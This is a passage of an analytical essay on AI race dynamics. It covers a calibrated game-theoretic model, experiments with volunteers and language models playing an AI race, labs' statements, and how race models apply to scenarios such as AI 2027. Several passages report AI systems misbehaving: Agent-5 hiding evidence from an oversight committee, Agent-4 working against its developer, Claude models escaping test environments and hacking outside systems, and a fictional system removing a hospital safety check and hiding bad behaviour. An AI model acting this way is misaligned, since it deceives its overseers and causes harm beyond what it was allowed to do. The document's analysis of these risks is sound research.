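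The research share is also very sensitive to κ. If the contest were half as strong, the labs would put 8 percent of their compute into capability research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it were twice as strong, they would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81 percent. The number of labs matters too, since the research share is 11 percent with two labs and 95 percent with four. Because its results depend so heavily on these inputs, the model can't be used to predict how hard labs will race.

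The assumed 50 percent is less of a problem. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic put in about 60 percent in 2025. Refitting κ so that labs race at 75 percent raises the risk to 79 percent and hardly changes the share of the gap that the contest accounts for when Gan removes it first.

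### If the danger is smaller

The assumed 75 percent risk at full speed matters much more. Gan repeats the exercise with 25 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The risk with the pause then falls from 40 percent to 10, so the imagined pause cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion as before.

| | Full-speed risk 75% | Full-speed risk 25% |
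|---|---|---|
| Value of a month at 50% research | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| A year's head start multiplies the odds by | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

On average, the hazard externality now explains more of the gap than the contest does. When the danger is smaller, labs need less temptation to race at 50 percent, so Gan's fitting formula produces a much weaker contest, as the second line of the table shows. The market for AI is the same in both columns, but a year's head start is worth a great deal in one and almost nothing in the other, only because Gan assumed a different risk.

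The method stops working when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. At 10 percent, a month of delay is worth only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent incentive for speed that already comes from discounting and the hazard externality. Labs would put more than half of their compute into capability research even if speed did nothing for their chance of winning. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for this kind of catastrophe, which is below the threshold.

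A lab's behaviour depends on how much danger its leaders believe there is, and the model assumes they believe the true figure. A lab could reach a 50 percent research share because it badly wants the prize or because it doubts the danger, but Gan's fit attributes the speed entirely to wanting the prize. A separate estimate of κ, perhaps from how customers have moved between AI companies after new releases, could test this. Until then, the finding that the contest dominates depends on the assumption that labs know they are running a 75 percent risk.

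### Short takeoffs

The fit also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then packed into fewer months, so each month spent at a given capability is more dangerous, and a lab avoids more danger by moving through quickly. This effect lowers the value of a month by 6.4 points for a 9-month takeoff, compared with 2.6 points for an 18-month one. For the 9-month takeoff, the value of a month is highest at a research share of 16 percent and falls as the share rises further. At a share of 50 percent, a lab does better either by slowing almost to a stop or by racing at full speed, so no value of κ will keep it there.

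Gan works around this by keeping κ at 0.075 and letting the labs choose their speed. They race at the 95 percent limit when the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months and at 33 percent when it is 36 months. The common rule still lowers the risk to 10 percent or less in every case. Keeping κ fixed is reasonable, since customers' loyalty to the first company to arrive has little to do with how long takeoff lasts, but the model no longer matches the worked example. Forecasts by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, put the median takeoff period between 9 and 18 months, so the fit fails for a good part of the range the group considers likely.

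The fit also fails if we are pessimistic enough about safety research. If the imagined year-long pause left a risk of more than about 49 percent instead of 40, no value of κ would hold the labs at 50 percent.

### Which numbers are findings

| Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 18 months, 75% at full speed, three labs | Inputs from the worked example |
| 40% after a 12-month pause | The 40% is from the worked example, and the pause is Gan's |
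| 50% research share, 5% safety share, six-month doubling of compute, 3% yearly discount rate, prize worth half the total | Gan's assumptions |
| Safety yield of 0.086, contest strength of 0.075 | Fitted to the inputs above |
| 69 months and 6% under a common rule, 57% if one lab slows, 53.6% with five times the safety compute | Findings that depend on everything above |
| Racing labs set a higher hurdle than a common rule, and full publication removes the difference | Findings that hold whatever the numbers |

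The model has as many fitted parameters as targets, so it reproduces the targets exactly, and the match is no evidence that the model is right. Some of the findings that depend on the inputs are more robust than others. A common rule is far safer than a race in all of Gan's reported cases, but the size of its advantage falls from 69 percentage points to 21 when the full-speed risk falls from 75 to 25 percent. The claim that one careful lab achieves only about a quarter to a third of what a common rule does is less robust than the direction of that advantage but more robust than its size, because Gan tests it for three levels of restraint but only with the baseline inputs.

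### Comparison with the scenario writers' own estimates

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), since published by the AI Futures Project, offers a rough check. It estimates that a 15 percent cap on compute for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid stage when AI improves itself) by a year. In Gan's model, a 15 percent cap delays the end of takeoff by only about seven months, and a 12-month delay requires a cap of 7.7 percent. Some of the difference probably comes from the starting points. Larsen and Dean's cap may take effect well before the Automated Coder exists. It would also be a deeper cut than in Gan's model, because in their illustrative disclosure of a company's compute use, 64 percent goes to capability research. Starting from 64 percent, a 15 percent cap would cause a delay of about nine months in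 Gan's equations.

Lifland and Gan both suggest that a safe takeoff would take years longer than a race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need international coordination. Takeoff under Gan's common rule takes 51 months longer than under the race, while the AI Futures Project estimates that the US has room for one year of delay.

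They differ more about what a long slowdown would achieve. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan in AI 2040, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Under Gan's common rule, the chance is 6 percent. Kokotajlo may be allowing for risks that the model excludes, such as cheating or dangers that continue after the takeoff period.

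## Checking the models against people, language models and companies

Gan's calibration describes how three labs would race if they weighed prizes and dangers as the model assumes. To see whether anyone behaves that way, researchers have had people and language models play a small AI race. What AI companies say about slowing down, and what they then do, is also some evidence. The models' predictions differ on how a developer reacts when a rival takes more risk, when the developer falls behind, and when the danger grows.

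| Model | A rival takes more risk | The developer falls behind | The danger grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races as it would have anyway | No prediction | Races until the game becomes a stag hunt |
| Stag hunt | Races too | No prediction | Needs less trust in its rival to pause |
| Race to the precipice | Can't react, because each team chooses once | Weak teams take more risk if they know only their own capability | Takes more care, by degrees |
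| Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model | Races too, unless the danger is high | Races to catch up while the leader waits | Moves from racing to pacing at a cutoff |
| Evolutionary simulation | Copies the rival, if it is conditionally safe | No prediction | Switches abruptly from unsafe to safe |

Evidence helps choose between the models only where these rows differ. For example, a company that races against racing rivals fits nearly all the models.

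### Volunteers in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them to play imaginary companies in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe work, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe work, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

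A player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to how often they chose unsafe work. The game had three versions, with maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. In the 60 percent version, a player who worked unsafely in half of the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, but only players who had won or tied could suffer one.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's attitudes to risk to predict how often they worked unsafely. To measure these attitudes, they first had each player choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70 units.

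Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players worked unsafely 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and people who chose bold gambles worked about as safely as people who chose cautious ones.

The two researchers added the 10 percent version after people didn't behave as their model predicted. Players in that version worked unsafely 64 percent of the time, significantly more than in the other versions. However, 69 percent of them were South African, against 23 and 43 percent in the others. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the level of risk has no clear effect on later rounds.

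The evolutionary model of the same game predicts a very different pattern, which *Humans Are More Diverse* gives for each version:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe play in the evolutionary model | Unsafe play by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56% |

People behaved much more safely than the model predicted at low risk and much less safely at high risk, and they showed no abrupt switch. This isn't quite a fair test, because the model gives a long-run average and each volunteer played one race. The model's thresholds may correctly show where the incentives change, but they poorly predict what people do in their first such race.

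### A race that is sometimes better to lose

Because only winners suffer setbacks, a player can sometimes do better by losing narrowly. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average, and a player's rival works unsafely throughout. If the player does the same, the two tie and each earns 68 before any setback. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, that is worth only 6.8 on average. If the player instead works safely in the first round and unsafely afterwards, it finishes half a step behind and wins nothing, but it keeps its 16.6 units of round earnings because it can't suffer a setback. Losing narrowly is the better plan whenever the maximum risk is above about 76 percent.

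In most race models, a disaster also ruins the losers, so nobody can escape it by coming second. The 90 percent version therefore isn't a good model of a race that could end in catastrophe.

The opposite strategy works against a rival who is always safe. A player who works unsafely for one round and safely afterwards finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race, one unsafe round brings only a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the 90 percent version, so this strategy is worth about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Always working safely is therefore never an equilibrium in the game.

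Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy of this kind to the always-safe, always-unsafe and conditionally safe strategies of the earlier simulations. A player using it starts unsafely and then copies its rival's previous move. In their evolutionary model, always-unsafe players dominate when the maximum risk is below about 20 percent, the new strategy between 20 and 60 percent, and conditionally safe players above that. Two players using the new strategy copy each other's unsafe first move for the whole race. The population therefore looks almost as reckless as before, although its members would switch to safe play if a rival did.

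The new strategy is a useful addition, because many volunteers did start unsafely and then respond to their rivals. The fitted model is less informative. With the rate of random switching set at 5 percent, it fits best when copying is very weak. At the fitted imitation strength of 0.01, a player has a 52 percent chance of copying someone who earns 10 units more, compared with 50 percent if earnings didn't matter.

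A model with that much noise will come fairly close to almost any moderate result. If all four strategies were equally common, half of all moves would be unsafe at every level of risk, because each strategy has a mirror image that plays the opposite move. The volunteers' figures of 56 to 64 percent aren't far from half. The fit shows that simple conditional strategies are compatible with what people did, but not that people used them.

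### Do people copy rivals or try to catch up?

After finding little effect of risk, the two researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it can suggest explanations but doesn't test them.

The clearest pattern was that a player's odds of working unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. That would raise a 50 percent chance of unsafe work to about 70 percent. Developers in a stag hunt would respond to a rival this way, as would the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which each threaten to race if the other does. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would not, because it races whatever its rival does.

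The size of the response depends on the method, though. Another regression in the paper allows each pair of players its own general level of riskiness. In that regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by 1.3 instead of 1.9 for a player who worked safely in the previous round, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from risky people who happened to meet, but players may also have made each other risky in the first few rounds, and this method can't separate the two.

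The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players worked safely in the previous round, a player who is one step ahead has about a quarter lower odds of working unsafely. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round. Players who had just worked unsafely, however, were somewhat more likely to do so again when they were ahead. So the data mainly suggest that careful players become less careful after falling behind.

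Even a firm result about falling behind would be consistent with several models, including the precipice model with private capabilities, the draft by Stafford and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to vary what players know about each other and whether a player who is behind can still win.

The experiment also can't show that competition caused the unsafe work, because every player had a rival. The two researchers acknowledge this limitation. A version in which people developed the technology alone, with the same payments and risks, would have provided a comparison.

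### Language models in the same game

A team based mainly in Ho Chi Minh City, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the game for *Humans Are More Diverse*. The team ran races between copies of the same model and compared them with the records of 340 volunteers. The seven models were two small ones from OpenAI, three from Google's Gemini Flash line, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

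Over the first five rounds, unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafely 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came closest to the volunteers' 56 percent, but it played differently. When the team sorted all the races into common patterns of play, more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none of them.

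The volunteers' play was much more varied than any single model's. People showed all 11 patterns that the sorting produced, while GPT-5-nano's play fell almost entirely into three and each Claude model's into two. The team also sorted the volunteers into four rough types. About half were aggressive starters and 39 percent were cautious starters. Only 6 percent belonged to a type defined by catching up, which is another reason to doubt that falling behind drove most of the unsafe play.

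The team also measured which facts about a race best predicted the next move. The rival's previous move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. It carried only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, whose play depended much more on how far ahead or behind it was. So two players who are equally careful on average can respond very differently to a rival, and a scenario that gives each lab a single "safety culture" score would miss this difference.

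Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch in the theory. It worked unsafely on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10 percent and on almost none when it was 90 percent. Its overall rate of unsafe moves, 33 percent, suggests that it was also mostly safe at 60 percent, where the evolutionary model predicts almost entirely unsafe play. Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones in the 60 and 90 percent versions but not in the 10 percent version, so two players who trusted each other would behave roughly this way. Claude Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself. The moves alone don't show whether the model worked this out or just reacted to a large number next to the word "risk".

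The team also ran races with three, four and five players, which bears on the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous. The rates of unsafe play at those sizes were 16, 27 and 22 percent for GPT-5-nano, and 84, 87 and 84 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Neither model's rate rose steadily. But larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions, so the team doesn't treat this as a test of group size.

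In these larger races, GPT-5-nano at first worked unsafely 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which seemed to be a reaction to falling behind. After the team told it to act as a bold risk-taker, the order reversed, with 50 percent when it was last and 63 percent when it was leading. This is probably because unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them tend to end up in front. Comparisons between leading and trailing labs in the real world have the same problem, since a lab may be leading because it took risks earlier.

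### The same payoffs in different words

A race model predicts the same behaviour when a game's wording changes but its payoffs don't, so rewording the game is a simple check on whether a player is responding to the incentives.

Most of the team's rewording tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It repeated the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and looked up the payoff for one round without error, but it was bad at applying the rules. It correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race 22 percent of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs 17 percent of the time.

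The team then presented the same game through eight stories. In a story about technology, the model never worked unsafely, even when the maximum risk was only 10 percent. In other stories it worked unsafely up to about a third of the time. The team also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story changed the model's behaviour in six comparisons when P meant safe, but made no difference when Q meant safe.

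In this part of the study, the model updated the state of the race correctly only one time in eight, and the team says it failed the test of understanding. These results therefore don't show skilled play that responds to subtle cues. The team also alternated the two meanings of the letters between repeated runs instead of trying both in every run, so what caused the difference is somewhat uncertain.

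In another variation, which showed Qwen the arithmetic for the next round, unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Only 3 percent of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference built up in later rounds, as each move changed the situation in the next round.

Larger models were sensitive to wording too. The team added one of six descriptions of the company's executive, from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The volunteers brought their own attitudes, and their average unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 percent from the most cautious group to the boldest.

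If a forecaster had language models play the labs in a scenario, then on this evidence, which labs slowed down would depend heavily on how the forecaster described their leaders. The simulation could still help find moves nobody had thought of, but the frequency of an outcome in the simulation shouldn't be used as its probability.

The comparison with people is also limited, because all the volunteers read about companies, supremacy, and choices labelled SAFE and UNSAFE. No group saw the same payoffs under neutral labels, so the study can't show how much of the volunteers' 56 percent was a response to the wording.

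### Would a lab pause if the others did?

Companies have much more at stake, but observers can't vary the rules, and the companies have reasons to shape what the public believes. The clearest statement so far came in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too.

Taken literally, Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The two games look alike otherwise, but a lab that knows its rivals will pause does best by pausing too in a stag hunt and by racing ahead of them in a prisoner's dilemma.

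He risked nothing by giving that answer, though, and he may have taken the question to be about an agreement that would bind his own lab. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would sign that too, since it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. Amodei's doubt that anyone could enforce an agreement also fits both games. Labs need enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma because each would like to cheat, and in a stag hunt because each needs to be sure that the others have stopped. It would be more revealing to ask whether a lab would hold back if every rival had verifiably stopped and nobody could check the lab itself.

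### The September calls to pace the frontier

Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing.

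Most race models predict that developers will ask for a common rule while racing without one, because a shared limit leaves all of them better off. Developers' calls for such a rule therefore support the general idea that labs are caught in a race they would like to slow, but they don't favour any one model.

The statements alone aren't enough to refute critics who think limits would mainly protect established companies, because a worried company and a greedy one could ask for the same rule. We could learn more from the design of the rule. A company that mainly wants protection should prefer a licence that is hard for newcomers to get, while one that mainly fears the danger should accept a cap that would end its own lead.

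In the worked example of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model with the 5 and 15 percent cutoffs, firms that care only about profit prefer mutual pacing when the hazard above the safety line is more than 5 percent a year. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If a 10 percent chance is spread over five years, the hazard is about 2 percent a year, and these firms would rather race. If it is spread over two years, the hazard is about 5 percent a year, right at the cutoff.

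So an executive who sincerely wants pacing probably expects the danger soon, thinks it is well above 10 percent, or cares about more than profit. This is a rough guide because the cutoffs come from invented growth rates. Still, it suggests asking company leaders what period their risk estimates cover, since they usually give a total probability without saying.

In the same model, if the danger is above the upper cutoff (15 percent a year in the example), a firm would slow down even if its rival kept racing, without a government organising it. Executives who ask for outside help are behaving as if the danger is below that level, or as if they would bear too little of it to act alone.

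### Warning and racing on the same day

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how several companies warned of danger and pressed ahead within hours of each other on 29 September 2026. OpenAI introduced products meant to make AI more independent in everyday life, including a new personal assistant. During the presentation, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a leaked prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

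Racing while warning of danger fits many of the models, so observing it does almost nothing to narrow the choice between them. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma do it, as do labs in a stag hunt that don't trust each other, firms in a market above Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical size, and countries in Tan's suicide region. Leaders who trust themselves more than their rivals would do it too.

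Whether executives believe the warnings matters more. If they don't, the labs might be in a game where both sides prefer to race, and a treaty wouldn't help them. A prospectus is weak evidence of belief, because companies list things that could go wrong partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Race models also treat a lab as one player with one estimate of the danger, but according to the Times report, employees raised warnings and executives overrode them. A company can employ people who fear catastrophe and still make decisions as if the risk were small.

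Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its own public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay is a small sign that he expects public shareholders to push for speed. None of the race models covered so far includes shareholders as separate players.

### The White House Accord

On the same day, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls:

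| Layer | Who does the work | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company's developers | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models don't hack systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checking | A separate team in the company | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal |
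| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of these groups and make sure the company fixes problems |

The wording about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements but leaves room for laws later. President Trump described it as morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

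In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because every lab still gains as much from arriving early. The audits could make labs safer at a given speed, but when the labs raced, the risk of catastrophe stayed above one half even with five times as much compute for safety.

The accord also lacks the penalties that pledges need in the evolutionary simulations, and the early view of rivals' internal progress that firms need in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals see the findings only if the company publishes them or shares them at the regular meetings. Requiring publication would be a small change to the text, and in the pacing model it would support restraint more than another layer of private checking would.

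The missing speed limit is weak evidence that the companies don't want one, because the President chose the occasion and had promised that day not to "stifle" the technology. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Nvidia, which also signed, sells chips to AI developers and so has reason to want them to keep buying. No Chinese company signed, so the accord gave an American lab worried about China no new reason to slow down.

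The accord could still produce better evidence about which game the labs are playing. If an outside auditor finds serious problems at one company and that company delays a model, the others will have to decide in public how to respond. In a prisoner's dilemma they would keep going and take that company's customers, while in a stag hunt they might slow down too if they believed the delay was real. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals would respond only slightly to a modest slowdown, so observers could easily miss their response.

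## Writing race dynamics into a scenario

To use a race model in a scenario, a writer has to translate the story into the model's terms and then translate the model's answer back into the story. The characters become players, and a reported lead becomes a gap in capability. Secrecy becomes a delay before rivals find something out, and a law may become a common rule. The writer then looks for places where the story breaks the model's assumptions, and writes the branch last. AI 2027 is useful for practice because it gives dates, leads and a vote count.

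### Translating the story

A player is whoever can change a developer's speed. At first that is OpenBrain's leadership, but by October 2027 it is an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. In the slowdown ending, the President shuts down the projects of the five American companies that trail OpenBrain. After that, one American player faces DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese company, so results for a market of six labs no longer apply.

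AI systems can become players too. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-5 keeps the committee from seeing evidence that would lead it to stop. Race models assume that developers make their own decisions, so a writer should stop using them at about the point where an AI starts steering those decisions.

A lead in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast research is moving. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research about 1.5 times as fast, so the gap is worth roughly nine months of research without AI. By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind, but in those two months OpenBrain's research has gone from 10 to 25 times its speed without AI, so the gap is worth between 20 and 50 months. DeepCent also works at about half of OpenBrain's pace. If OpenBrain stopped and DeepCent kept to that pace, DeepCent would need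 about four months to catch up, and most race models need this catch-up time as an input.

In a scenario, secrecy creates the lag that Fudenberg and Koh model between building a capability and revealing it. OpenBrain is already training Agent-2 in January 2027 and still hasn't released it in May, so a competitor that judges OpenBrain by its products is at least four months out of date. China's information is more current because it has a spy inside the company. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a shorter lag makes mutual restraint easier because each side can see whether the other has slowed, so spying could make a slowdown easier to agree on. The US catches the last spy in August, two months before the committee votes on whether to slow down.

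A law is a common rule only if it limits the speed of everyone in the race. An American law can be a common rule for American labs but one-sided restraint in the race with China. The kind of limit also matters. One proposal by the AI Futures Project would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. In Gan's takeoff equation, such a rule would weaken φ, the boost that a lab's models give to its research, but leave the lab free to choose x, its research share, so Gan's results for a limit on research shares don't apply to it.

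Writers can easily skip checking whether a model's assumptions fit the scenario. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm can stop, but its capability never falls. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which could speed up research 70-fold, and replaces it with Safer-1, which speeds it up 20-fold. The model doesn't let a firm lose capability like this. A writer who uses it anyway should count the lost capability as part of what the firm gives up by slowing, and can let the danger drop at once instead of waiting for safety work to catch up.

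Each branch in the scenario should include the condition that leads to it. If the text says "DeepCent paused because it trusted the inspectors" instead of just "DeepCent paused," readers can dispute the reason.

### Directions, reversals and borrowed numbers

In nearly all the models, a larger prize for arriving first makes developers less careful. Higher enmity has this effect in the precipice model, and a bigger gain from a firm's own progress has it in the pacing model. In Gan's calibration, halving the prize's share of what the labs stand to win slows them as much as halving the strength of the contest. The main exception is Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing pact, where a leader that doesn't fear losing has no reason to share.

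Developers also go too fast whenever part of the danger falls on others. Identical developers do at least as well under the best common rule as they do when racing, because the rule could always require what they would have done in the race. A writer can rely on the direction of these results without choosing a model, as long as a catastrophe in the story would hit everyone.

Other results reverse when an assumption changes:

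| What happens in the story | One result | Opposite result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More developers join | More danger | Less danger | Whether a developer that loses the race can still cause a catastrophe |
| Developers learn more about each other | More danger | Less danger | Whether they learn a rival's strength before one final choice, or see its conduct while they can still respond |
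| Every developer gets more compute | More danger | Less danger | Whether the field is so crowded that developers expect to lose by building AGI, and whether safety gets harder faster than capability grows |
| One developer holds back a little | Rivals slow down | Rivals speed up | How big the prize is for the number of developers |

For the last row, Gan's condition is that rivals follow a small slowdown if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps anyway, where N is the number of labs. With five labs, the prize would have to be more than 15 times that amount, so a story with five evenly matched labs should rarely have the others slow down to match a cautious one for commercial reasons alone.

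The five closures in AI 2027 are an example of how to use the table. Whether the closures make the world safer depends on whether the trailing companies' systems could have caused a catastrophe. If they could, closing the projects removes five sources of danger, although the merger models give different predictions about how the remaining developers would behave. If only the first superintelligence matters, the main gain is that fewer companies are pressuring OpenBrain to hurry. The story focuses more on a harm that these models leave out, as the committee's members begin to fantasise about using the combined project to take over the world.

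The third group is magnitudes, which a writer shouldn't quote as forecasts. A scenario that cites Gan for "an 18-month race" or a 75 percent risk, for example, is citing the scenario writers' own illustrations. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives the same 75 percent figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Even if he is right, that figure would be wrong for a story in which labs spend a fifth of their compute on safety.

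### The two endings of AI 2027

Both endings of AI 2027 start from the same facts. Researchers have circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, someone has leaked their memo to the New York Times, and DeepCent is two months behind. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears, while in the other, OpenBrain carries on.

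The committee is voting on whether to slow down alone, because nobody on it expects DeepCent to stop. The story therefore doesn't support reading its endings as the two equilibria of a stag hunt, where each side holds back because it trusts the other to do the same. Slowing down alone needs a stronger reason than that trust.

The two-by-two game can give a threshold for voting to slow down. Let q be the chance of doom if OpenBrain continues. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for doom, slowing down unilaterally is worthwhile if it brings the chance of doom below (9q − 1)/8. A member who puts q at 10 percent should vote to continue however much safer the slowdown would be. If q is 20 percent, slowing down has to bring the chance of doom below 10 percent, and if q is 50 percent, below about 44 percent.

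So the same game supports both endings for people who read the evidence differently, and a 6–4 split is about what one would expect from ten people with an ambiguous memo. But the story never gives the members' estimates, so a reader can't tell whether the six were worried enough to justify slowing. They also had to consider that slowing OpenBrain does nothing about DeepCent's model, which is probably misaligned in the same way. For a member whose estimate was 20 percent, this would be a strong argument against slowing, because slowing might not halve the danger.

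The slowdown succeeds because the government intervenes from outside the game. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead, and a model with fixed budgets would probably leave the two developers tied. But the President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to move the trailing companies' compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, against about 10 percent for DeepCent, and by February it is ahead again. A race model allows this ending but gives little reason to expect it, because the ending requires a government willing and able to transfer the compute within weeks. A version without the transfer would have tested slowing down more fairly.

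In the race ending, AI 2027 has China, now three months behind, offer large concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The game can show how large the concessions would have to be. Suppose victory is worth 10 and doom −90. If the President thinks the chance of doom is 2 percent and that victory is otherwise certain, continuing is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8, so China would have to offer concessions worth four fifths of outright victory. At 10 percent, continuing is worth nothing and the President should accept almost any offer. The low estimate makes the refusal easy to support, but it is low because Agent-5 has been arranging the evidence, which no race model would have predicted.

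According to a summary of AI 2027, the company leaders and defence officials who decide whether to slow down would themselves lose a lot of power by doing so. This gives them a private incentive to race on top of the national one. A model with one payoff per country would leave out that private incentive.

### The 2026 scenarios

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a close race among three American companies. OpenBrain leads NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs by a month, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. After a NeuroMorph system removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die, the company finds that its models have become better at hiding bad behaviour. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4 to 9 percent, but OpenBrain doesn't slow down, and its lead grows.

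OpenBrain's response fits Gan's three-lab results, where rivals hardly react to modest restraint by one lab. It would also fit a prisoner's dilemma, so the match with Gan shows only that the scene is plausible. NeuroMorph's decision is harder to find in a model. It changes its share of compute for safety because of an accident. Later, when the government moves most of OpenBrain's compute to the merged Elaris, the merged company's safety share goes to 20 percent. Race models tie safety spending to leads, rivals and beliefs about danger, so an accident can affect spending only by changing a belief. Here it mostly changes the belief of the company that caused it, which seems realistic.

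NeuroMorph and Elaris then merge to beat OpenBrain. A merger leaves fewer competitors, which usually helps, but it can also bring the second-placed team closer to the leader. In the precipice model with public capabilities, a closer rival makes the leader cut its precautions. The scenario can leave open which effect is larger, because the White House orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, judging it "more likely than not" misaligned. At those odds, the two-by-two game supports a shutdown even if it hands China the lead, provided the shutdown noticeably reduces the danger.

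*AI 2040* assumes that America acts wisely but requires its rivals to behave believably, as the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged the assumption when he told the news site Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the group would recommend what was good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

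The scenario gives China a reason to agree. China shares the worry about losing control, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would improve its position. This answers the objection that a follower won't sign a deal that keeps it in second place. But a tie makes the deal less attractive to the leader, who gives up an advantage, and the scenario assumes the leader's agreement without explaining it.

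The deal also depends on how long a cheater would need to reach an intelligence explosion. The plan assumes that inspectors can find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and the group calculates that a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade. Gan's equation gives a comparable answer under rough assumptions. A project with 1.5 percent of a leading lab's compute, and no way to get more, would need about 15 years to get through the takeoff period, but only three and a half if its stock of chips doubled every six months. So the plan relies much more on controlling new chips than on finding the last of the old ones, and a scenario in which the deal fails might begin with chip smuggling or a hidden chip factory.

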